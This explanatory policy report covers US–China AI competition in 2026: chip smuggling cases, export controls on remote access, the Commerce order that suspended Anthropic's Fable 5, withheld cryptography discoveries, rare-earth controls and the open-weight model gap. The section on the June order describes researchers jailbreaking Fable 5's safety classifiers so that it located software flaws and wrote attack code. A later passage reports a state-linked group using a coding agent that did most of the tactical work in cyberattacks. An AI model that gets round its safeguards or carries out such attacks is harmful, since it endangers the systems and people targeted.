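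The most specific smuggling allegation is in an indictment that the Justice Department announced on December 8. Prosecutors accuse Shuwei Shao, a Chinese businessman, of paying for servers with Nvidia chips for Megaspeed and its customers and arranging for the servers to be shipped to China. They say he worked with a co-founder and a former sales manager of the American server maker Super Micro to divert more than $2.5 billion worth of servers. Prosecutors first charged those two in March. Megaspeed and Super Micro are not charged. Megaspeed has said its business is lawful, and Super Micro blames "three rogue individuals" and says it stopped dealing with Megaspeed in February 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026).

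Very little of this has been through a court. A former Super Micro contractor pleaded guilty in October. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial. Shao and the sales manager are fugitives. In Singapore, police found too little evidence to charge Alice Huang over suspected false declarations about server purchases. They did warn her for knowingly playing down her role in the company, and the government barred her from returning. Police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people. Some American officials suspect that Huang had ties to Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies it, and Reuters could not verify the reports.

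### How many chips reach China illegally

Nobody has a count of the chips smuggled into China. Epoch AI guesses that they make up about a third of the country's computing power, which implies roughly 430,000 H100 equivalents. That guess is the median of a wide range, so the true number could be far from it.

If the charges hold up, prosecutions give a minimum number of smuggled chips. At about $38,000 per chip, the earlier unofficial price of an H200 with its share of the server, $2.5 billion would buy about 65,000 chips. That is about 15% of the stock implied by Epoch AI's guess, and close to the 60,000 to 100,000 H200s that Nvidia seems to have sold legally to China in its latest reported quarter. A separate case involves 917 allegedly smuggled servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*, or about 7,300 chips if each server held eight.

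These sums can't confirm Epoch AI's estimate, because the cases may overlap and the price is approximate. But a single alleged scheme of this size makes it hard to dismiss smuggling as trivial. Smuggling also affects how to judge the H200 policy, because some of the chips Washington licensed in 2026 may have replaced chips that Chinese buyers would otherwise have obtained illegally.

### Huang's testimony and the split in the administration

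At the Senate hearing on December 3, Huang acknowledged for the first time that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced chips to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Mollman and Feldman report that Huang maintained Nvidia had complied with export controls and was improving its safeguards. He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). He also told Congress that he had seen no evidence of Megaspeed diverting chips. The indictment, which came five days later, does not show that he knew otherwise, but Nvidia has delayed its quarterly report while it examines possible export violations.

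The supply-chain explanation, if true, suggests that the new rule will be hard to follow. Nvidia sells much of its output through server makers such as Super Micro, which sell to cloud companies, which rent to customers of their own. The rule requires companies along this chain to find out who the final customer is. If Nvidia, with its resources, could not do that, a small data center in Thailand will struggle. Several senators favored a less charitable explanation, that Nvidia had little reason to look closely at a good customer. The chronology fits either explanation. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed a month after the government asked for its records, and nothing made public so far establishes what Nvidia knew before then.

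The administration itself has been divided. The clearest public sign is in the press release for the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. BIS normally writes its own rules, and agencies rarely announce that somebody else wrote one. Perhaps the White House had taken the subject away from a bureau whose head had reportedly pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, or perhaps the Commerce Department wanted it known that the restrictions were not its idea. The wording is consistent with both explanations and does not show which officials opposed what.

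Within about a week, the administration restricted one of Nvidia's markets and helped Huang, the executive who had argued most persistently for selling into that market, return to the company. President Trump telephoned Huang twice during his brief absence, according to Huang's testimony, and Vice President Vance offered to have officials reassure the board about his return.

### The bills in Congress

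The legal basis for the rule is narrower than its purpose. BIS has authority over exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, so it wrote the rule as a control on moving chips to a data center that will serve Chinese customers. Applying this control is straightforward when a seller ships chips for that purpose, but less so when the chips have been in place for a year and only the customer changes. The rule treats that change as a transfer requiring a license. Morrison Foerster also calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of data centers that served Chinese companies before the rule "contestable." A company facing penalties could well challenge either point in court.

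The Remote Access Security Act would remove much of this doubt. It would amend the Export Control Reform Act to let BIS regulate remote access directly, issue licenses for it and punish violations, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The House has passed the bill, and a Senate version, S. 3519, has sponsors from both parties. The law firm Freshfields gave it a "meaningful chance" of becoming law, either alone or as part of the annual defense bill. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from IAPS, a think tank that supports the legislation, argues that the Senate text defines cloud services too narrowly.

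The bill would also cover data centers inside the United States, which the rule does not. A Chinese company can rent chips there without any export of hardware that would need a license. In a May analysis of the bill, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued for restricting access to foreign and American data centers at the same time, because restricting only the foreign ones would encourage Chinese companies to turn to American ones. The gap in the November rule may be less damaging than it sounds, since American authorities can inspect a data center in Virginia or order it to cut off a customer far more easily than one in Johor. But it would still leave Chinese developers with the computing power that BIS says it wants to deny them.

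Two other proposals concern physical chips. Brian Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in January, would let Congress review and block licenses for chip sales to China, much as it can with arms sales. The Chip Security Act, introduced in both chambers in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location. Tracking would help most against the conduct alleged in the Super Micro case, in which servers are moved after a lawful sale. It would not address remote access, because a rented chip stays at its declared location.

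### Objections and replies

Supporters see the rule as overdue. In a statement published as *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, said that it closed loopholes China had exploited "for years". Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) lists critics' three main problems with the rule: the choice of countries, the capacity to enforce it, and the cost of complying.

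The choice of countries on the list is debatable. Singapore and Malaysia appear in the known investigations, and one of the reported rental deals was in Indonesia. The larger deal, however, was in Japan, which is not on the list. BIS can reply that the list is meant to address smuggling and that the remote-access control applies in Japan too. BIS can also add countries later, so a company planning a data center in an unlisted country can't be sure that country will stay off the list.

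Enforcement is a more serious difficulty. BIS has to learn what customers are doing on machines in other countries, often through companies with a commercial interest in not finding out. In the Megaspeed case, American agents carried out their on-site check the year after the investigation opened, with help from Singapore's police. BIS therefore makes exporters, factories and data centers do most of the checking and threatens those that fail to do it. This should work reasonably well for large operators that need Nvidia's next generation of chips, but a shell company set up for one purchase has much less to lose.

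The rule mainly burdens friendly countries. Thailand is a US treaty ally and Singapore a close security partner, yet their cloud companies now need licenses that their American competitors don't. Washington can defend the exemption by arguing that it can hold an American parent company to account. Governments in the region may see it more as industrial policy, and similar resentment helped end the Biden framework. Singapore responded cautiously, saying it was reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

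EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry warned on November 17, days before the Shenzhen summit, that it would take countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally. Beijing has clear reasons to oppose the rule, but its interests differ somewhat from those of China's AI companies. Chinese officials had spent the year limiting imports of Nvidia's H200, but they could not easily stop those companies from using Nvidia chips in Malaysia. By making that harder, Washington may shift some demand to Huawei, as Beijing wanted.

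## Limits on foreign access to American AI models

The controls on chips and rented computing power are meant to stop Chinese companies from training strong models. In 2026 the US government also restricted who could use finished American models. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, that it needed a license to give any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5, the more widely used of the two, became available again on July 1.

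### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests resembling work on a cyberattack.

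Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found a way around the classifiers (a "jailbreak") and got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating an attack. According to Rozenshtein (2026) in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the flaws minor. It later reported that several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could reproduce the attack code.

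Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But if the result is right, the order denied foreigners something they could already get from a Chinese model. The government could still reasonably worry that a small gap in the safeguards would lead to a larger one, because the underlying model had the dangerous abilities.

A letter sent to Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon gave the company 90 minutes to comply with limits on foreign access to its AI models, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). The limits covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Because the company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, it could comply only by cutting off everyone.

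Access returned in stages. On June 26 Commerce let trusted partners use Mythos 5 again and exempted foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). 9to5Mac reports that more than 100 American institutions were approved. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but refuses harmless coding requests more often. Commerce dropped the license requirement for both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

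### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce acted through an "is-informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a single company that it needs a license for particular exports, effective immediately. BIS had sent such letters to Nvidia about chips for China. The letter to Anthropic cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation aimed at military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require a license for every foreign person.

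It is also unclear whether a person who uses a model over the internet receives an export. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might control: the model's weights, its outputs and access to it. The weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But they stay on the company's servers, so controlling them would affect foreign employees who handle them and hardly any customers. Some outputs might also qualify, since the law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, which may include tools for cyberattacks.

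Access is the hardest to fit into the law. The BIS opinions that had left chip rentals uncontrolled also exempted remote use of cloud software. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that BIS does not treat "theoretical or potential access" to a technology as a release of it. The government's best counterargument is probably that access allows distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers, so enough access amounts to a slow transfer of the technology. However, the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States exempt object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The article finds no good reason to treat distillation more strictly.

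Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff lost access, sued on June 23, but Commerce lifted the order a week later, before a court had to settle the matter. In November BIS tied its remote-access rule to the chips themselves, perhaps to avoid basing a lasting rule on the June letter's broader theory.

### How controlling a model differs from controlling a chip

Export controls on chips work before delivery. Once an H200 is in a data center in Johor, the US government can threaten its owner but can't normally turn the chip off. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can still cut off access, because every request passes through it. This can happen quickly. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 worldwide in an evening, while Nvidia took about eight months to get its first H200s into China after President Trump approved the sales.

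Limits on access work only while the developer holds the only copy of the weights. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model indefinitely, even if a government orders it withdrawn.

Restricting a model may also make theft more attractive. In *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, prepared for a congressional commission on China, Lohn (2026) argued that China would have to steal the then unreleased Mythos to learn what it could do. AI companies also hold thousands of newly discovered software vulnerabilities, which are themselves worth stealing. Without strong security inside the companies, a strict access policy therefore mainly keeps out people who obey the rules.

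The two kinds of control also treat people differently. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If using a model is a release, then letting an Indian engineer on a work visa use Fable 5 in San Francisco is an export to India. The rule exempts green card holders.

A ban on foreign access matters a great deal to AI companies because it can lock out their own engineers. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, report that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading labs are foreign-born, and conclude that such a ban locks out most of their engineers. This conclusion is too strong, since many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents. But losing even a fifth of a research team would hurt a lab, and some of the people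 shut out in June may have been the ones who could fix the jailbreak.

Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. If it can separate users by nationality next time, it may be able to keep a restricted model running for Americans. Another order would then do much less harm to the United States, which might make one more likely, but it would harm foreign customers just as much.

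### The claim of a de facto licensing system

MacCarthy (2026) argues in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that Washington now has a "de-facto licensing regime" in which officials decide which models to release to the public, which to restrict to approved users, and which to withhold from everyone.

The government's formal powers are more limited than that. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, lets developers give the government up to 30 days to review an advanced model before release, but it expressly creates no licensing requirement. The Biden administration's control on model weights never went into operation. That leaves the is-informed letter, which relies on the contested legal theory described above.

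Companies also cooperate with the government voluntarily. When the June order ended, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for testing. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told the government who they were. HSF Kramer doubts that such cooperation is really voluntary when the Commerce Department can impose export controls overnight.

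The arrangement has become more settled since July, but it is still not based on a licensing law. On September 1 Anthropic made Fable 5.1 generally available and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, according to *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, 2026). By December the leading companies had also made commitments in a "White House Accord". Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and chair of the administration's "SI Force", invoked the accord when he called on the companies to act responsibly, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

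MacCarthy is right that Washington can stop a release and that companies now plan around this. But the public evidence is limited to one order and one staged launch, and Fable 5.1, a very capable model, still went on general sale. The process is also less orderly than the word "licensing" suggests, because a license normally comes with published criteria and gives its holder some protection. Commerce restricted Fable 5 three days after launch, even though the American and British governments had both reviewed it before release, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. Companies therefore bear much of the burden of a licensing system without the protection of a license.

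### The cryptography findings of December

In December the government's influence extended to discoveries AI companies had made with their models. On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) gives no algorithm names or methods. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when".

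Three days earlier the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography. These methods are meant to withstand quantum computers, and they use different mathematics that does not share the weaknesses. The NSA said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting systems in use, but the agency did not describe them.

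Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. On December 3 the center's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the finding was new and valid, but would not identify the algorithms. Britain is a close ally with its own code-breaking agency, but Whitehouse still had to refer questions to the NSA about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret.

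Knowing first helps a state defend itself mainly by giving it time. A government that knows which algorithms are weak can start by replacing them in its most sensitive systems, while one that knows only that some are weak has to guess or replace everything at once. The companies have moved up their own switch, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

The weaknesses also have offensive value, because an intelligence agency that can break a cipher before others stop using it may be able to read their messages, including old ones it has recorded. Nothing public shows that the United States has done this. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public, which may mean that an attack is still impractical or very expensive.

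The head start may be short. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so a third could well do the same, and the two note in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". Foreign researchers now know from the announcement that there is something to find. Because the companies are also withholding the exact dates of discovery, outsiders can't work out how long Washington knew before London did.

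Anthropic handled an earlier finding more openly. In July it published a full technical paper describing an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures. The US government got an advance copy then too, but Anthropic also told HAWK's designers in June. Withholding the December methods is easier to justify, because the affected algorithms are in use and publication would help attackers before anyone could replace them. However, most governments have to accept the warning without seeing the methods.

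### Arguments over the limits

The argument for restricting access is based on misuse that has already happened. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used the company's coding agent to attack about thirty organizations. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the AI did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that the attacks succeeded in a small number of cases. A stronger model could help such a group do more damage. An export letter can stop access within hours, while a new law might take years.

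It is less clear whether a nationality rule would stop such a group. American AI companies already officially refuse Chinese users, but many people in China get in through foreign proxies. A spy who can pose as a customer in another country can probably pose as an American. The worldwide shutdown did keep such users out, but it also cut off the people defending networks. Commerce partly addressed this problem by restoring Mythos 5 to defenders first, though only to American organizations.

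Allies object mainly to the dependence. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the episode to GPS, the American satellite navigation system. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal until 2000 and could still deny it in a crisis, so Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, replies that the order may have been a genuine, even if disproportionate, response to a security problem and was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. His point about motive is fair, but Legion's staff in Canada lost access regardless.

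A related objection is that restrictions send customers to China. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model the day after the order and advertised its borderless access. The order gave Z.ai a good sales argument, though the company must have begun developing the model before the order was issued.

Some critics suspect the government was punishing Anthropic. The Pentagon had earlier labeled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous killing or domestic surveillance, and the digital rights group EFF says the administration has repeatedly singled it out. The government's request to OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence against that suspicion, since it shows concern about another company's models, though Anthropic had received an order rather than a request.

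Anthropic does not dispute that the government should be able to block a dangerous model. Two days before the directive, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party, according to *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026). The company objected to the government's evidence and procedure, saying that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments" (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The administration's own executive order, issued ten days before the directive, had ruled out the kind of mandatory review Anthropic was asking for, though the administration could argue that it had no better tool because Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law.

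## China's rare-earth controls and the trade truce

Washington can restrict AI chips and models because American companies lead in both. China has a similar hold over rare earths, a group of 17 metals that manufacturers use in small amounts in magnets, coatings and lasers. On October 9, 2025, Beijing announced export controls on rare earths that also covered goods made in other countries. About a month later, under a one-year truce, each government suspended some of its newest restrictions on the other. The two governments have since extended the truce to January 10, 2027.

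### Why refining matters more than mining

Rare earths are fairly common in the earth's crust, but they occur mixed together, and their chemistry is so similar that separating them can take hundreds of steps. The process also produces a lot of toxic waste. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Most estimates of its share of mining are between 60% and 70%.

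Refining is a tighter bottleneck than mining because ore from a new mine still has to be processed. On these figures, refineries outside China can handle less than a tenth of the world's supply. New mines in Australia or California therefore do little for magnet makers until someone also builds a refinery outside China.

Chip factories depend on rare earths, although a finished AI chip contains almost none. Toolmakers coat the insides of etching machines with yttrium oxide, which withstands the plasma that etches circuits into silicon. The coatings wear out, so factories regularly need replacement parts. Rare-earth magnets drive the motors that position wafers inside lithography machines. Data centers also use these magnets in hard disks and cooling fans, and use erbium to amplify light in long fiber-optic links.

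China also dominates the supply of gallium and germanium, which are not rare earths. Manufacturers use both in semiconductor components and telecommunications equipment, as Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) explains. Beijing controls them under separate rules that have their own expiry date.

### The October 2025 controls and their American models

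In April 2025, China began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths, including yttrium, dysprosium and terbium. In October it issued six more notices. Five of them covered another five rare earths, processing equipment, technical know-how, battery materials, and synthetic diamond and other very hard materials, according to the law firm Pillsbury's *China Suspends Export Controls Certain Critical Minerals Related Items*.

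The sixth, MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), set out China's claim to control exports of some foreign-made goods. It applied to certain magnets, parts containing them, and sputtering targets, which are slabs of material used to deposit thin films on wafers. A foreign company would need a permit from the ministry to export these goods to any third country if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of their value.

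Suppose a Japanese company puts $1 of Chinese dysprosium into a $1,000 magnet assembly and sells it to a toolmaker in the Netherlands. Under Notice 61, the sale would need Beijing's permission. Under the American *de minimis* test, US rules usually apply to a $1,000 product only if it contains more than $100 or $250 of controlled American parts.

| Subject | China's October 2025 notices | US rules |
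|---|---|---|
| Foreign goods with domestic content | Chinese rare earths worth at least 0.1% of the product | Controlled American parts worth more than a set share, usually 10% or 25% |
| Foreign goods made with domestic technology | Listed goods made with Chinese mining, refining, magnet-making or recycling technology | Goods made with American technology, software or equipment |
| Subsidiaries of listed companies | Refusal in principle if the listed parent holds at least 50% | License requirement if listed companies together own at least 50% |
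| Advanced chips | Case-by-case review of materials for logic chips at 14 nanometers or below and for memory chips with at least 256 layers | Case-by-case review or presumption of denial, depending on the chip and the buyer |
| Help from citizens | Limits on Chinese people assisting foreign rare-earth and magnet producers | Limits on Americans assisting advanced chip factories in China |

The ministry defended the controls as common international practice, according to SMM's *Ministry of Commerce*, and the table partly supports this claim. But the Chinese threshold is at least 100 times lower than the usual American one, and Notice 61 covered exports to every country, while the US chip rules treat friendly and hostile destinations differently. China's product list was narrower, naming magnets and targets but not the finished chips that the American rules cover.

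The notice could still have affected almost every AI chip, since the most advanced ones all fall below 14 nanometers. It treats Taiwan as outside the mainland for export purposes, so a Japanese supplier would have needed a Chinese permit to send TSMC a target made with Chinese yttrium. The supplier would have been in much the same position as TSMC is under American rules when a Chinese customer orders a chip.

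Beijing may not have been able to enforce such a rule. It depended on each supplier declaring Chinese content to the next company in the chain, a requirement that White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* describes. Few companies know where an input worth a thousandth of a product's value came from. China's main sanction would have been to cut off a supplier that failed to comply, a serious threat to a magnet maker but a weaker one to a company several steps down the chain.

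### From escalation to truce

On September 29, 2025, the US Commerce Department announced the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms. China issued its notices ten days later. Pillsbury suggests they may have been a response to this rule and to new Entity List designations. The rule may well explain the timing, though officials had almost certainly begun drafting the six technical notices before it was announced. In *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains*, Baskaran (2025) pointed to another motive, which was to strengthen China's bargaining position before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi.

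Washington threatened a 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Officials then negotiated in Kuala Lumpur in late October, and the two presidents settled the truce in South Korea a few days later. China suspended the six notices on November 7, before the main provisions on foreign-made goods were due to take effect on December 1. Only the part about re-exporting Chinese-made goods had already taken effect, and it had applied for about four weeks.

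The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule and port fees on Chinese ships for a year. It also cut its fentanyl-related tariffs by 10 percentage points and kept a further tariff increase on hold. China agreed to buy American soybeans, suspend retaliatory tariffs and end its investigations of American chip companies, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025).

The United States described broader Chinese concessions on minerals than China did. The White House said that China would issue general licenses amounting to the "de facto removal" of controls imposed since 2023. Pillsbury found no mention of general licenses in the Chinese announcements that followed. The licensing system China introduced in April 2025 was still operating more than a year later.

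Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a two-month extension of the trade truce on September 23, 2026, and said the two sides were exploring a "bigger deal", according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). He also said China was meeting its soybean commitment but falling short on other farm goods. Both governments put the extension into their own rules in November.

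The extension may be so short partly because the tariff side of the deal has changed. American courts have struck down the tariffs Trump imposed under emergency powers, and his administration plans to replace them under a different law. Beijing said it would adjust its own tariffs in response to what Washington does, according to Reuters' *China Extends US Trade Truce by Two Months* (2026).

### What remains suspended in December 2026

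| Measure | Imposed by | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Six notices of October 2025, including the claim over foreign-made goods | China | Suspended to January 10 |
| Near-ban on sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard materials to the United States, with stricter checks on graphite | China | Suspended to January 27 |
| 24% additional tariff on American goods | China | Suspended to January 10 |
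| Port fees on US-linked ships, and measures against 27 American organizations | China | Suspended to January 10 |
| Affiliates Rule | United States | Suspended to January 10 |
| Port fees on Chinese ships | United States | Suspended through January 9 |
| Licenses for seven rare earths, from April 2025 | China | In force |
| Licenses for tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium products | China | In force |
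| Ban on dual-use exports to the US military | China | In force |
| 10% additional tariff on American goods | China | In force |
| Chip controls and the Entity List itself | United States | In force |

China set the later date for gallium and germanium in a separate announcement on November 24, according to *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (Wang, 2026). If the main truce lapsed on January 10, American buyers could still get licenses for these metals for another 17 days.

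Suspending a control often makes licences easier to get without removing the need for them. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) reports that Chinese exporters must still apply to supply dual-use goods to any of 16 listed American organizations, but that the ministry has said it will approve applications that meet its requirements.

BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) delays the Affiliates Rule without repealing it, and China has done the same with its notices. If neither government acts before the deadline, the restrictions return. Both must therefore keep renewing their suspensions to maintain the truce, and each renewal gives them an opportunity to ask for more.

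Of the controls still in force, the April licensing system matters most for chipmaking because it covers yttrium. *中國稀土禁令發威！* (July 2026), an article in the Taiwanese technology outlet TechNews, reported a 150-fold price gap for yttrium oxide, presumably between buyers inside and outside China. It linked the tightening to American tariffs and to remarks about Taiwan by Japan's prime minister.

By October, Japanese officials and traders were warning that an yttrium shortage could disrupt semiconductor production within months, and Japan was asking the United States to help persuade China to relax its controls. EconoTimes' *China Defends Japan Export Curbs Amid Yttrium Shortage Warning* (2026) attributes this to the Financial Times. Because Japan's Tokyo Electron is a leading maker of chip tools, a dispute between China and Japan could slow American chip supplies even if the US–China truce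 holds. China can therefore put considerable pressure on the chip industry without reviving the October notices.

### Whether the truce held back American controls

*U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack*, a January 2026 paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, concluded that the US administration had "effectively paused" new competitive actions toward China. According to the paper, the administration decided against new export controls or sanctions over Chinese cyberespionage because it feared upsetting the truce. The Commerce Department also withdrew a plan to restrict imports of Chinese drones.

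The Affiliates Rule is the clearest evidence for this. BIS had already published the rule, so the government plainly wanted it, but it suspended the rule in return for China delaying its mineral controls. The decision to license H200 sales is weaker evidence. It fits a policy of avoiding conflict with Beijing, but officials also believed that selling American chips served American interests, and they might have made the same decision without a truce.

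The restraint never covered the whole US government. CNAS notes that Congress wrote limits on American investment in China into law in late 2025, and that the Federal Communications Commission issued a rule restricting imports of foreign drones that December. The rule applied to drones from every country, perhaps to avoid provoking China. Ma, writing in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, complains that Washington kept imposing or proposing restrictions on technology, investment and biotechnology throughout the truce.

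CNAS wrote its article in January, so it can't show what happened during the rest of 2026. The November rule on overseas data centers is the main evidence against a complete pause. BIS released it a week after both sides extended the truce, and it took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. BIS probably wouldn't have chosen that timing if fear of Chinese retaliation had been decisive.

The Nvidia scandal is one possible explanation. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The administration may have judged that the political damage from doing nothing outweighed the risk to the truce. The rule also stayed within the truce's published terms. Washington had promised to suspend particular measures, but the White House text does not rule out new ones.

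China's initial response was mild. A week after threatening countermeasures, its Commerce Ministry extended the suspension of export controls on gallium and germanium. Beijing may be waiting for January, but it passed up an easy way to retaliate.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than CNAS's. The truce kept the Affiliates Rule suspended and probably discouraged other measures that Beijing would have seen as deliberate escalation, but it did not stop the administration from closing a gap in existing chip controls once domestic pressure had grown.

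### How mutual dependence restrains both sides

The logic can be written as a simple inequality. A government gains from a new restriction when

B > L + p × R

where B is the benefit it expects, L is what its own companies lose, p is the chance that the other side retaliates, and R is the damage retaliation would do. A state that depends on its rival for something essential faces a large R. Before October 2025 Washington may have thought p was small, since China had never applied its controls so widely. The October notices raised that estimate.

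Dependence restrains a government only if it expects the other side to exploit it. China and the United States depended on each other just as much in September 2025, before the truce, and escalated anyway. The truce followed a month in which each had shown that it would use the other's dependence against it.

By the same reasoning, each side has a motive to reduce its dependence on the other. If the United States could get refined rare earths elsewhere, it could restrict chip exports to China more freely. On the trip that produced the truce, Trump signed minerals agreements with Japan, Malaysia and Thailand, and Washington has since pursued supply chains with allies through Pax Silica. Beijing's limits on H200 imports serve the equivalent purpose for chips by preserving demand for Chinese processors.

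Restricting exports tends to weaken a country's leverage over time because it encourages others to develop alternatives. The 150-fold gap in yttrium prices gives companies a strong incentive to refine it outside China, just as American controls gave Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei. Threatening restrictions without enforcing them erodes that leverage less, which may be why Beijing has kept renewing the suspension instead of enforcing the October notices or repealing them.

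The two countries are unlikely to end their dependence on each other at the same speed. A shortage of yttrium can hurt factories within months, but a refinery takes years to build, and China expects to need years to match the best American chips. Whichever side becomes independent first will have less to fear from retaliation. The other side will foresee this and may use its own controls while they still have some effect.

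## China's downloadable models and home-made chips

In December 2026, the best downloadable Chinese model was about three months behind the best American models on public sale. Huawei's most powerful chip had roughly half the processing power of a chip Nvidia began shipping in 2022. This contrast makes it debatable whether American chip controls have slowed China.

### How researchers measure the gap between models

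Researchers usually measure a lag in months by giving the models the same tests and finding when the leaders first reached the follower's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with the Progress Index, a scale from the testing company Artificial Analysis that covers models from different years. On December 3, the top open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

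The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4. It grew to 93 days without any change in Kimi's score, because the count increases daily until a better open-weight model comes out. The "three months" figure therefore depends partly on how recently a Chinese company released a model. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release, and Kimi K3 was 95.

The method also makes the follower look slightly closer to the leader than it is. American scores jump with each release, and a model that scores between two American releases is matched to the date of the later one.

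According to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index in October was GLM-5.3, from Z.ai (also called Zhipu). It matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. That estimate covers only cybersecurity. On its general index, Epoch AI found in May that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January.

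The seven-month lead cited in January 2026 also came from Epoch AI, but it was the average lag of Chinese models behind American ones since 2023, counting both open and closed models.

### Why the estimates differ

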